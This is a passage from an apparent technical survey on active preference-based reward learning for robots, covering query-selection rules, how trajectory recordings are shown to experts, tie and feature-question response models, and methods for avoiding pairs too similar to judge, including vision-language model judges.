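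An earlier rule called disagreement already started from pairs of rewards. As Bıyık and colleagues describe it in the APReL paper, the learner looks for two sets of weights that are both likely but disagree strongly, plans the best trajectory for each and shows the expert both. Maximum regret has the same structure but measures the difference by its consequences. If the robot follows path P, which is best under weights w_P, when the true weights are w_Q, its regret is

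r(w_P, w_Q) = c(P, w_Q) / c*(w_Q)

where c(P, w_Q) is the cost of P under the true weights and c* is the lowest possible cost. Wilde and colleagues add the regret in both directions and multiply by the posterior probabilities of both sets of weights:

P(w_P) P(w_Q) [ r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P) ]

The learner shows the pair of paths with the highest score. Each path is the best one under some weights, so people never see the random or aimless runs that can confuse them.

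In the route example, taking A when w = 2 costs 12 instead of 9, a ratio of 1.33. Taking C when w = 0.25 costs 9 instead of 5, a ratio of 1.8. The ratios for A-C sum to 3.13, compared with at most 2.36 for A-B and 2.17 for B-C. Because the four values of w are equally likely, the learner asks about A and C, which is also the pair with the highest information gain.

Once the probabilities become unequal, the formula can score two copies of the same path above two different paths. A path has a ratio of 1 under its own weights, so two copies of A score 2 before weighting, not 0. After the owner picks A over C, two copies of A planned for w = 0.25 and w = 0.75 score 0.30, while A-B scores only 0.20. In their driving experiments, Wilde and colleagues avoid this problem by defining regret so that the best path has a regret of zero. Subtracting 1 from each ratio does the same here. A-B then scores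 0.030, while A-C scores 0.009 because w = 2 has become so unlikely. The learner therefore moves on to A-B without needing a rule against repeats.

Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain over ten questions, repeating each test 200 times with simulated experts:

- **Driving, four features.** Information gain came closer to the true weights, but the two rules ended with equally good paths. Maximum regret was ahead from the second question to the eighth.
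- **Driving with extra features.** After ten questions, the typical path chosen with information gain was still about 5% worse than the best one, and some were 20% worse. With maximum regret, the error was close to zero after eight questions.
- **A mobile robot, 19 features.** Neither rule learned the weights well. Maximum regret nevertheless found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions, while information gain still had an average error of about 15% after eight.

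The advantage was therefore largest when there were many weights to learn. In the four-feature driving task, the simulated experts also answered correctly 94% of the time with maximum regret and 84% with information gain. Paths with high regret have very different costs, so the rule tends to produce easy questions without modelling the expert's uncertainty. The learner assumed the expert was right 85% of the time for every pair, and still did well with experts whose errors depended on the gap in cost between the two paths.

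A further test supports judging a learner by its paths. Wilde and colleagues generated 8,000 estimates of the weights and checked how each performed in new traffic situations. Path error in the original situation had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the new ones, compared with 0.28 for weight error. Neither was a useful predictor for the mobile robot, because its features referred to particular areas of its map, and learning how to cross one part of a building is little help in predicting what the user wants in another.

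The comparison involved no human experts. In the driving tasks, maximum regret chose from planned paths, while information gain chose from random ones. Wilde and colleagues say that using the planned paths for information gain did not change the results. For the mobile robot, both rules used the same planned paths because information gain did very badly with random ones.

Maximum regret also needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any set of weights. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) see this as its main practical weakness. A learner that already plans a candidate for each draw meets this requirement, but one that relies on a pool of old recordings may not have a planner.

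### Counting only the differences that matter

Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide which differences between rewards matter by supplying a function f(w, w′) that measures how similar two rewards are. The function might compare the best trajectories under each reward, or how each reward ranks a set of trajectories.

Ideally the learner would choose the question after which its draws are most similar to the expert's true reward. It doesn't know the true reward, so Ellis and colleagues let another posterior draw stand in for it. The aim becomes a posterior in which any two draws are similar according to f. Applying Bayes' rule gives a score that the learner should maximise:

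Σ_q E_{w,w′}[ P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′) ] / E_w″[ P(q | w″) ]

For each possible answer, the formula averages the similarity between pairs of draws, giving more weight to pairs in which both draws make that answer likely. All the draws come from the current posterior, so the learner doesn't have to sample again for each possible answer. It has to compare every draw with every other, but f does not depend on the question, so the learner can store the comparisons and reuse them for all candidate pairs.

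For the delivery robot, f can simply be 1 if two values of w lead to the same best route and 0 otherwise. The score is then the expected chance that two draws will agree on the route after the answer. It starts at 0.375, and an identical pair leaves it there. A-B and B-C would each raise it to 0.47, and A-C would raise it to 0.57. All the rules except volume removal therefore pick A-C as the first question.

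The rules disagree later. Suppose further answers leave only w = 0.25 and w = 0.75, equally likely. Both lead to route A, so every question has a score of 1 and none can improve the choice of route. Information gain still gives A-B a score of 0.035 bits, so a learner that used it would keep asking questions to distinguish two values of w that lead to the same route.

That distinction could matter on another map, where the robot might have to choose between route A, which crosses grass, and a fully paved route of length 6. If w = 0.25, route A is equivalent to a paved route of length 5 and is better, but if w = 0.75, it is equivalent to one of length 7 and is worse. The designer therefore has to choose f with the robot's future tasks in mind. Using information gain doesn't require predicting those tasks, since the aim is to learn every parameter.

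Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f:

- **Log-likelihood** measures how well one reward predicts the choices that someone with the other reward would make in a set of test pairs.
- **EPIC distance** compares two reward functions after removing differences that cannot change the best policy, such as scale.
- **ρ-projection** turns the rewards of a set of trajectories into softmax probabilities and measures the distance between the two lists. For routes A, B and C, it puts w = 0.25 and w = 0.75 only 0.29 apart, but w = 0.25 and w = 2 are 1.04 apart.

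Ellis and colleagues proved that information gain is a special case of their rule, in which f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w after the answer. Choosing one question at a time also has a guarantee if f meets the diminishing-returns condition that information gain fails, but they acknowledge that the scores in common use don't meet it.

In all their experiments, the learner made its queries in one setting and used the reward in another. In the first, trajectories were lists of 15 numbers, ten of which followed a different distribution in the new setting. The second simulated a robot feeding a patient. The queries involved one robot arm, a Sawyer, and the learner had to learn where to hold the spoon with another, a Jaco. In the third, the queries compared comments from an online forum for veterinary questions, and the learner then had to judge writing in a philosophy forum,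 using features such as readability and sentiment.

The new rule outperformed information gain in every experiment, by up to 85%. In the first experiment, each version of the rule also did best on the measure it was designed for. But with the forum comments, log-likelihood eventually beat ρ-projection on ρ-projection's own measure. Ellis and colleagues suspect that this is because the learner looks only one question ahead, or because some measures suit some tasks better. So a designer can't assume that the f used to judge the result is also the best one for choosing questions.

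All the experts were again programs, which agreed with the true reward about 95% of the time. The experiments also gave the new rule an advantage unrelated to ignoring irrelevant parameters. Its test pairs and trajectories were meant to represent the setting where the reward would be used, while information gain used only the setting where the questions were asked. Ellis and colleagues did not compare the two within a single setting, which would show how much of the improvement comes from ignoring irrelevant parameters.

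## Presenting the recordings and taking the answer

A selection rule compares two trajectories by their features, but the expert sees only recordings of them. If the recordings don't show a feature, the expert can't judge it, and the answer won't mean what the response model assumes. For example, an expert who sees only a route drawn on a map can't object to the robot's speed.

### Clips, order and instructions

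A clip has to show enough behaviour to judge, yet be short enough to remember. In *CLARIFY* (2025), which looks for pairs that people can tell apart, each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 50 time steps. That is long enough to see whether a walking robot is steady, but not whether a delivery robot was right to take a detour. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) used 64-step segments in their main experiments for *PAWS*. They argue that a single step gives people too little context, while long trajectories are hard to judge reliably.

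Longer clips also make it harder to work out which steps made the expert prefer one clip to another. An answer about a whole clip constrains only the total value of its steps, and many sets of step values give the same total. Taranovic and colleagues measured the effect on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 simulated answers for each. The learner succeeded in 63% to 67% of attempts when it trained its policy on the estimated value of single steps, and in 78% when it used the estimated value of whole clips. This is less of a problem for a learner with only a few reward weights, because those weights determine the value of every step.

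The two clips normally share a starting state, and showing them side by side lets the expert compare them moment by moment. Taranovic and colleagues did this with ten people from outside the research team, who could play, pause and stop each video. Each person judged 50 pairs in which a robot arm pressed a button and 50 in which it opened a door, and had to pick a winner each time. If the clips play one after the other, the expert can give each full attention but has to remember the first while watching the second. Replaying the clips helps with this but takes time.

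A drawn path, like the arrows on a map that Tung and colleagues used, avoids the memory problem because the expert can see the whole route at once. It suits a reward that depends only on where the robot goes. If the reward depends on speed, hesitation or jerky movement, the expert needs a video.

People who are unsure may also favour one side of the screen. If the learner always put its best guess on the left, it would mistake this habit for a preference. Suppose the owner in the lawn example favours the left recording as if it had an extra 0.5 of reward. The owner would pick the detour 79% of the time when it is on the left and 57% when it is on the right, compared with 69% without the habit. If the learner chooses the sides at random, the owner picks the detour 68% of the time on average, so the habit does almost no harm.

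Instructions can shape the answers more directly. In *CLARIFY*, the researchers labelled the clips themselves, using a checklist. For the walking robot, they chose the clip in which it stood more stably. If the clips were equally stable, they chose the one in which it moved faster or more smoothly, and if that was equal too, the one with the more upright posture. The checklist followed the components of a known reward, so the researchers could check their answers against that reward.

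Using such a checklist with a real expert would defeat the purpose, because the expert would be applying prescribed preferences instead of their own. It also rules out trade-offs, because any visible gain in stability outweighs any loss of speed. A weighted sum can imitate that only by giving stability an enormous weight.

### Virtual reality and two flat-screen views

de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, tested whether people give the same answers when they see the same trajectories in different ways. They simulated a small wheeled robot that drives past boxes and a person standing still. Four policies, trained to behave differently from one another, supplied the trajectories. For each pair, the researchers ran two of the policies from the same start to the same goal, and they discarded runs that hit something or crossed their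 own path. This produced a pool of 500 pairs.

Thirty-one people each judged 25 pairs in three views, which gave 2,325 answers:

- **Virtual reality.** Participants wore a headset and watched the robot from where the simulated person stood.
- **First-person video.** A flat screen showed the robot from the same place, with the camera following it.
- **Top-down video.** A flat screen showed the whole path from above, with a wooden mannequin in the person's place.

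The views appeared in random order, as did the pairs within each view. The two runs played one after the other, without replay, and participants had to choose one before moving on.

Participants gave different answers in different views for almost a third of pairs. Their answers matched between virtual reality and the top-down view for 69.2% of pairs, between virtual reality and the first-person video for 68.6%, and between the two flat-screen views for 67.0%.

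It is unclear how much of this the views caused. People sometimes change their answer even when the view stays the same, and there is no baseline for how often that happened because nobody judged a pair twice in the same view. If participants had picked the run they really preferred 81% of the time in every view, with independent errors, two answers would have matched 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19²). Ordinary mistakes could therefore account for the whole figure. Answers from the two flat-screen views also matched each other no more often than either set matched the answers from virtual reality.

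The direction of the changes is better evidence of an effect, since random mistakes should cancel out. When their answers differed, participants tended to prefer shorter and straighter runs on the flat screens, including some that passed closer to the person. In virtual reality they accepted more curved runs that left more room. They also leaned towards straighter runs more in the top-down view than in the first-person video. de Heuvel and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, because they had not controlled how the two runs in a pair differed.

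They then trained a reward model on the answers from each view, and a policy that gave this learned reward a weight of 20% and the original task reward 80%. The table shows averages over 1,000 random scenes, with a policy trained on the task reward alone for comparison:

| Measure | Virtual reality | Top-down | First-person video | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the person (m) | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
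| Path length (m) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Travel time (s) | 9.6 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| Area under the path (m², lower is straighter) | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Runs ending in a collision (%) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

Two of the policies fit the pattern in the answers. The virtual-reality policy kept the greatest distance from the person, and the top-down policy drove the straightest. The first-person policy doesn't fit, because it took the longest and least direct routes even though participants had leaned towards more direct runs in that view than in virtual reality. Each view had only one policy, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

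Participants felt more confident about their answers in virtual reality than in either flat view. About 81% ranked it the most useful view, and 91% ranked it the one they would most like to use. They also found it more fun, but did not rank it significantly easier. The study had no independent measure of whether their answers were more accurate. De Heuvel and colleagues recommend using the same interface throughout a data set, which is sensible even if the effect turns out to be small.

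### Video in place of a live robot

All three of these views showed a simulated robot. Most evidence about live robots comes from studies of how people react to a robot rather than which of two trajectories they prefer. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) summarises several of these studies. Woods and colleagues found that people's responses to an approaching robot generally agreed well with their responses to a video of one, but warned that video may not work for scenes that depend on interaction. In another experiment, people were more engaged by a real robot seen over a video link than by an animated character, so a computer rendering may not be equivalent to real footage.

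*Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 1,944 participants, describes earlier findings as mixed. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues combined 34 studies on the subject in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) cite that analysis and Woods's work to support the limited claim that video produces similar subjective feedback as long as the robot's task is fairly simple.

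Video therefore seems a reasonable substitute when the expert only has to watch a simple task. It is riskier when the preference depends on how close the robot feels. Answers in virtual reality and on flat screens also seemed to differ in that case.

### Comparisons by people with paralysis

Shankar and colleagues used video to study how much work it takes to give feedback. Ten adults with full or partial paralysis from conditions such as stroke or spinal cord injury watched first-person and overhead recordings of a mobile robot fetching objects in a kitchen. The researchers wanted to learn how fast the robot should move, how often it should notify the user and how much distance it should keep.

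Each participant tried three methods, in varying order. Filling in a questionnaire about the settings took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds. Commenting on the video in their own words took 6 minutes 16 seconds, after which a language model turned the comments into rules for the robot. The third method asked participants to compare every pair of configurations. Each context can have up to m(m − 1)/2 pairs for m configurations, and covering them all required 153 comparisons. The researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, and by then participants had completed 41 comparisons on average. At that rate, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

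Participants also rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard survey whose scales include mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration. They rated comparisons as more burdensome than free comments on every scale. They also rated free comments as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for free comments than for the questionnaire, but only because of one participant who was already exhausted from having just done the comparisons. Shankar and colleagues present the scores as a chart, without test statistics, and only ten people took part.

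The study is stronger evidence against exhaustive pairing than against comparisons in general. Shankar and colleagues included every pair to allow for circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No single reward function can express such preferences, so a learner that assumes a reward function can skip most pairs. Participants in the CRED study answered only six queries per task with each system. Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen comparisons ask too much of people with severe impairments, but they did not test this. They also did not compare the robot behaviour the three methods produced.

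### "About equal" and rankings

When experts must choose one of two recordings, as de Heuvel and Taranovic both required, an undecided expert has to guess, and the learner treats the guess as evidence. *CLARIFY* let labellers skip an unclear pair. The learner ignored skipped pairs when it estimated the reward, but used them to help choose clearer pairs later. A third option is to offer "about equal" as an answer and treat it as evidence about the reward.

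Bıyık and colleagues add this option to the Bradley-Terry model with a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that the expert can perceive:

P(expert picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(expert picks B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B)))

P("about equal") = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(expert picks A) × P(expert picks B)

If δ is 0, the third answer has zero probability, and the other two follow the usual model. If A is better by exactly δ, the expert picks it half the time.

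With δ = 1, the grass-averse owner picks the detour 45% of the time, the shortcut 14% and "about equal" 41%. The grass-tolerant owner answers "about equal" 37% of the time, so that answer hardly helps to tell the two owners apart. But it is strong evidence against a grass weight of −5, because an owner with that weight would give it only 5% of the time. Choosing a route shows which side of the boundary between the two routes the weights are probably on, and answering "about equal" shows that they are probably near that boundary. In the lawn example, the extra option raises the expected information only slightly, from 0.15 to 0.17 bits.

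In simulations with 100 random rewards per task, Bıyık and colleagues found that the "about equal" option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. Using the "about equal" answers instead of discarding them helped in the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks but made very little difference in the abstract linear system. In another test, each simulated expert had a different threshold between 0 and 2, which the learner had to estimate together with the weights. Learning was slower than with a known threshold but still faster than with strict choice.

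The experts in these simulations followed the formula, but the user studies by Bıyık and colleagues allowed only strict choice. A real person might say "about equal" because the clips look the same or because their differences balance out, and the formula treats both cases alike.

The expert can also rank three or more trajectories. Choosing the best of three provides at most 1.58 bits, while a full ranking of three has six possible results and provides up to 2.58 bits. A learner can treat the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of three and then the better of the remaining two. For the three delivery routes in the previous section, an owner with w = 0.25 would have an 81% chance of picking A first and a 92% chance of then picking B over C, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 74%. But the expert has to keep more recordings in mind, and a ranking can't express a circular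 preference.

### Asking which feature decided

An expert who prefers the detour could have several reasons. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison with a question about which feature was most responsible for the choice. Their response model assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. In the form they fitted to people's answers, it is

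P(expert names feature f | w) = exp(β |w_f ΔΦ_f|) / Σ_i exp(β |w_i ΔΦ_i|)

Here ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two trajectories on feature f, and β sets how reliably the expert identifies the right one.

In the lawn example with β = 1, the grass-averse owner names grass 60% of the time and the grass-tolerant owner 18% of the time. Choosing the detour alone raises the probability that the owner is grass-averse from 50% to 73%. If the owner also names grass, the probability rises to 90%.

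Basu and colleagues applied this to driving, using features such as speed, distance from other cars and lane position. They built a pool of 7,000 queries from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations, so every trajectory was the best under some reward. In simulations, the learner found the true reward faster with feature questions than without them, even when the simulated experts made mistakes.

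In a pilot with a few real users, comparisons were more reliable when a feature question followed, with an estimated β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. For a reward gap of 0.5, that means picking the better trajectory 94% of the time instead of 69%. The feature question may have made people think harder. But the learner also chose different pairs for the two conditions. When a feature question followed, the two trajectories in a pair differed in fewer features, which may have made them easier to compare.

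Letting simulated experts answer "I don't know" to the feature question also helped. After 40 queries, the learner assigned the true weights a probability of 0.016, compared with 0.012 when the experts had to name a feature. When the selection rule also predicted who would say "I don't know", the probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues suspect that this prediction interacts badly with volume removal, the rule they used to choose queries.

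In the main user study in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, ten students each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons that came with feature questions. They then compared the resulting driving in ten new situations. They chose the version learned with feature questions 74% of the time and rated it higher for matching what they wanted. However, each query with a feature question contained two questions, so the study doesn't show whether feature questions are better than asking more comparisons. The method also needs features that people can understand, which rules out most features learned by a neural network.

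### Marking the good and bad parts of one trajectory

Two trajectories can be hard to compare if each contains a different mistake. Cui and Niekum, in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, show the expert a single trajectory instead. The expert marks the points where it turns from good to bad or back again, and labels each part. The learner treats every step in a good part as an action that is best in its state, and every step in a bad part as one that isn't:

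P(action a is good in state s | R) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(α Q(s, a′))

P(action a is bad in state s | R) = 1 − P(action a is good in state s | R)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and α sets how reliable the labels are assumed to be. If two actions are equally good and better than all others, the formula gives each a probability of at most 50%, even though the expert should mark both as good.

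To choose a trajectory, the learner draws rewards from the posterior and takes candidates from the best policy for each one. It then predicts how the expert would label each step and keeps the candidate with the highest expected information gain. Cui and Niekum considered building a trajectory one informative action at a time, but this could produce odd movements such as going back and forth between two places. A trajectory planned for a single reward has a consistent purpose, which should make it easier to judge.

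They tested the method on grids of 64 squares. Each trajectory had eight steps, and the expert needed about two marks to divide it up, which gave the learner eight labelled actions. The learner improved much faster per question than it did with random trajectories. An older method, which asks the expert for the right action in each of several uncertain states, did better per question at first, but critiques gradually caught up. Measured by the expert's effort, critiques did better than both alternatives.

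That last comparison treats placing one mark as being as much work as demonstrating one action. But to place a mark, a person has to watch the whole trajectory and find where it goes wrong. The experiments don't measure how hard that is, because a program with access to the best policy supplied all the labels. The learner also needs far more computation than it does for comparisons. For every step of every candidate, it samples the posterior twice, once for each possible label, and has to solve a planning problem at each step of the sampling.

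## Pairs too alike for the expert to tell apart

As the learner gets closer to what the expert wants, its questions become harder to answer. The posterior narrows, so the rewards drawn from it are more alike, and so are the behaviours planned for them. In the route example, this led to more duplicates after the first answer. When behaviour can vary smoothly, the pairs differ only slightly.

Suppose a robot has to learn how far from a person it should pass. The expert's ideal is 1.2 metres, and the reward for passing at x metres is −10(x − 1.2)². Each draw is a guess at the ideal distance, and its best candidate passes at exactly that distance. The table shows three pairs of draws, with the chance under the Bradley-Terry model that the expert picks the better candidate:

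| Distances in the two candidates | Visible difference | Reward gap | Expert picks the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m and 1.5 m | 1 m | 4 | 98% |
| 0.85 m and 1.35 m | 0.5 m | 1 | 73% |
| 1.025 m and 1.275 m | 0.25 m | 0.25 | 56% |

From one row to the next, both draws move halfway to the ideal. The visible difference halves, but the reward gap falls to a quarter, because the reward is nearly flat around its peak. By the last row, even an expert who sees every detail is almost guessing. A real expert may not notice a 25-centimetre difference on video. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for this, so neither does information gain, which relies on the same model.

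Learners that train neural network policies also have a problem that *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) calls policy bias. Each new policy usually starts from the previous one, so its runs resemble the earlier runs even after the reward estimate has changed. Giving each agent its own reward network may not help, since Driss and colleagues found that such networks can end up nearly the same.

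### Alike or equally good

An expert may be unable to choose between two recordings because they look the same, or because they look different but are equally good. An expert whose ideal passing distance is 1.2 metres probably can't see any difference between 1.19 and 1.21 metres. The same expert can easily see the difference between 0.9 and 1.5 metres but has no reason to prefer either.

When two trajectories look alike, the remedy is to change the pair or record it in a way that makes the difference visible. An answer of "about equal" gives the learner very little information about such a pair, because it fits almost any ideal distance. The same answer is valuable for the pair at 0.9 and 1.5 metres, because it places the ideal near the midpoint. The learner should keep that pair and use the tie as evidence, as Bıyık and colleagues do.

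Forcing the expert to choose between equally good options also distorts the estimate of how strongly they prefer one option to another. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues this for language model answers, assuming that people who would have declared a tie pick at random. In the lawn example with a threshold of 1, if the grass-averse owner has to guess whenever they would have answered "about equal", they choose the detour 65% of the time, and a learner using the ordinary Bradley-Terry model infers a reward gap of 0.64 instead of 0.8.

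*Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024) trains the reward model to give similar values to any two behaviours the expert called equal. This suits pairs that are visibly different but is riskier for pairs that look alike, because an expert who overlooked a slight tilt of the cup would teach the robot that tilting the cup doesn't matter.

A learner can also try to predict which differences an expert will miss. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) does this with a just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. It compares each new candidate with one it has already produced and models the probability that the expert can't tell them apart.

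*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) argues that choosing pairs by how much the reward networks disagree, as infomax does, makes the problem worse. It shows, using an approximation, that this disagreement is largest when the two clips are equally good. If each network's estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the disagreement is nearly three times as large for two equally good clips as for two clips whose rewards differ by 3.

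The proof assumes that a network's errors on the two clips are independent. That is reasonable for clips that look different, but a network makes nearly the same error on two nearly identical clips, so the errors cancel and the disagreement disappears. The argument therefore shows that the rule favors clips of equal value, but it shows much less about clips that look alike.

### How often people can't decide

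Kadokawa and colleagues measured how often people fail to choose. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk in 25 ways, combining five body heights from 29 to 61 centimetres with five body tilts from −8 to 8 degrees. Five participants each answered the same 105 questions in random order. Each question showed two candidate videos and a reference video of the target posture, which was level and 45 centimetres high. Participants chose the candidate closer to the reference or answered "Can't decide". They had to consider both height and tilt, but could weigh them as they liked.

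For each candidate, the researchers calculated an error e, and they measured the difficulty of a pair by the difference d between the two errors:

e = (height error / 40 cm + tilt error / 20°) / √2  and  d = |e_A − e_B|

When d was low, participants couldn't decide on around 60% of pairs. The share fell as d grew, and above 0.4 all five participants could always decide. One such pair compares a perfect posture with one that is 16 centimetres too high and tilted by 4 degrees. When participants did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of d, and always right when it was above 0.3.

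Letting participants leave pairs undecided evidently kept out many wrong answers. On the hardest pairs, if they had guessed on the 60% they left undecided and been right on 80% of the rest, their accuracy would have been 62%. Some answers counted as errors may also have been reasonable, because the measure weights height and tilt equally and a participant might not.

However, d measures how much better one candidate is than the other, so a low value doesn't mean the two look alike. A robot standing 8 centimetres too low and one standing 8 centimetres too high have a d of zero, though their heights differ by 16 centimetres. The 60% therefore covers both pairs that look alike and pairs that look different but whose candidates are equally far from the target. It is also a rough figure, since there were only five participants.

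*CLARIFY* reports a similar test in which the researchers themselves judged pairs of clips from three simulated tasks: turning a dial, hammering a nail and walking. For each task they used three sizes of difference in true reward, with 20 questions per size in each of three runs. As the difference grew, they skipped fewer pairs and agreed with the true reward more often. Mu and colleagues also labelled their own clips, using 60 questions per size, and were likewise less accurate when the difference was small.

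These labellers knew the tasks well and followed their own checklists, so their results probably show the best that people can do. Both tests again measured how much the options differed in reward, not in appearance. In all three studies, people struggled when two options were close in value, but none of the studies shows how often this was because they couldn't see a difference between the options.

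### Training policies that differ

DAPPER, the method that Kadokawa and colleagues propose, trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model, and compares its runs with those of older policies. It also trains a second network, D, on the expert's "Can't decide" answers to predict whether the expert could choose between two runs. While a new policy trains, it maximises

r = 0.4 × (learned reward) + 0.6 × (average of D against the older policies)

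The policy thus gets a bonus for behaviour whose value the expert could tell apart from that of earlier behaviour. PB², the method of Driss and colleagues, instead rewards any difference a classifier can detect. Kadokawa and colleagues tried a version that directly rewarded distance from older policies, and found that too much exploration made it slower to reach the target.

In DAPPER's experiments, a simulated expert couldn't choose between two runs whenever d fell below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.4, DAPPER learned the target posture with the fewest questions. Without the bonus, it needed over three times as many, and methods that compared runs from a single policy failed to learn the posture within 2,000 questions. DAPPER still needed hundreds of questions, which is a lot for a person to answer.

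DAPPER beat the standard method even when the simulated expert could judge every pair, because policies trained from scratch covered more varied behaviour. Part of its advantage is therefore unrelated to hard pairs. Retraining means a wait of 12 to 13 minutes for every ten questions, but DAPPER still took only about half as long overall as the fastest version of the standard method.

### Picking clear pairs from a stock

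CLARIFY works with clips recorded beforehand, so it can't create new behaviour. It trains a network to map each clip to a point, so that the distance between two points indicates how easily the expert could choose between the clips. One part of the training moves two points apart if the expert chose between their clips, and closer together if the expert skipped the pair.

Another part uses the answers themselves. It takes two answered pairs, with winners a and a′ and losers b and b′, and increases

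dist(a, b′) + dist(a′, b) − dist(a, a′) − dist(b, b′)

This brings winners near other winners and losers near other losers. It trains on pairs of answers, so 100 answers provide 4,950 training examples. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into place, the success rate was 40% with neither part and 68% with both.

The learner estimates how often pairs at each distance have been clear and samples more from the distances where clear pairs outnumber skipped ones. From this sample, it asks the expert about the pairs on which its reward networks disagree most. On four tasks with a simulated expert that skipped close pairs, 47% to 76% of CLARIFY's questions were clear, compared with 13% to 32% for OPRL, which chooses questions by disagreement alone.

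The researchers also labelled 100 pairs for each method in each of three runs on the walking task. They could answer 63% of CLARIFY's questions and 53% of OPRL's. Their answers matched the true reward 87% of the time with CLARIFY and 67% with OPRL, and the final policies scored 421 and 266. The advantage in accuracy is large, but the researchers did the labelling themselves and had a stake in the outcome.

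CLARIFY pulls together any pair the expert skipped, including clips that look different but are equally good. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measures visible movement instead. It estimates how tightly the positions of the robot's gripper cluster in each clip and keeps the 30% of pairs with the least clustering, which removes clips in which the robot barely moves. Of the remaining pairs, it picks those whose main directions of movement differ most.

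Adding SENIOR to an existing method, MRN, raised average success on six robot-arm tasks from 54% to 97%. Some of the gain came from a bonus for exploring states that the expert seemed to like, but choosing pairs by movement also helped on its own. The expert was a program that compared true rewards, so visual similarity did not affect its answers. The result therefore shows that the learner learned more from clips with more movement, but not whether people would find those clips easier to compare. Choosing pairs by movement would also work badly for some preferences, such as wanting a robot to wait until a person has passed.

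### A vision-language model as judge

Some researchers replace the human expert with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, found that such models also struggle with similar pairs. They took images from recordings of successful robot runs and asked five open-weight models which of two images showed more progress. The further apart the two frames were in the recording, the more visible the progress:

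| Frames apart | Declined to choose | Correct when they chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

Some tasks had no recordings long enough for the last two rows, so the averages are not strictly comparable. On the drawer-opening task alone, the models gave no preference for 61% of the closest pairs and 12% of the most distant.

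With an earlier prompt, the judge also tended to favour the candidate that came later, and sometimes attributed details of one image to the other. Wu and colleagues largely removed both faults by having the model analyse each candidate separately before comparing them, and by encouraging it to decline when unsure.

SPEAR trains a small network to predict the probability that the judge will answer, and multiplies it by the pair's information gain. On the drawer task, it reached a 30% success rate after 960 questions, compared with 1,640 for a method that chose pairs at random. The judge declined 30% of SPEAR's questions and 56% of the random ones, so the two methods used almost the same number of answers, 676 and 729. Nearly all the saving came from asking fewer questions that the judge couldn't answer.

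Kadokawa and colleagues got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. It left 24% of DAPPER's questions undecided and answered 85% of the rest correctly. For the standard method's questions, it left 47% undecided and answered 62% of the rest correctly.

### What easy pairs leave out

A learner that asks only easy questions may never learn fine distinctions. For example, if it only asks experts to compare a robot that brushes past people with one that keeps three metres away, it will learn that people want some space but not how much.

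Three of these methods did worse when they chose pairs for clarity alone. When CLARIFY took the pairs most likely to be clear, success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on the sweeping task, probably because the questions became too similar. DAPPER learned more slowly when it strongly favoured the older policies that were easiest to compare with the new one. At the setting Kadokawa and colleagues recommend, DAPPER's published formula selects older policies almost uniformly, so its benefit must come mainly from training policies to differ.

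Wu and colleagues compared four selection rules on the drawer task, using a simulated judge that declined and erred about as often as the real ones:

| Selection rule | Success halfway through training | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% | 14.0% |
| Information gain only | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| Chance of an answer only | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| Both multiplied | 58.4% | 80.7% |

Clarity mattered more than information gain in this test, but learning was fastest with both combined. The combination's final lead over clarity alone could be due to chance, since results varied widely between runs.

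More clear answers don't always produce a better policy, though. In CLARIFY's experiments on the walking task, 16% of OPRL's questions were clear, against 36% for a simpler method, yet OPRL's policy earned twice as much reward. OPRL also used an ensemble, so its questions may not explain the whole difference, but the result suggests that a few informative answers can help more than many easy ones.

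A pair that is easy to tell apart can sometimes test a fine distinction. In the passing example, comparing 1.025 with 1.275 metres tests whether the ideal is above or below their midpoint of 1.15. Comparing 0.65 with 1.65 metres tests the same thing, because the midpoint is the same. But these options are a full metre apart, and the expert's chance of picking the better one rises from 56% to 73%.

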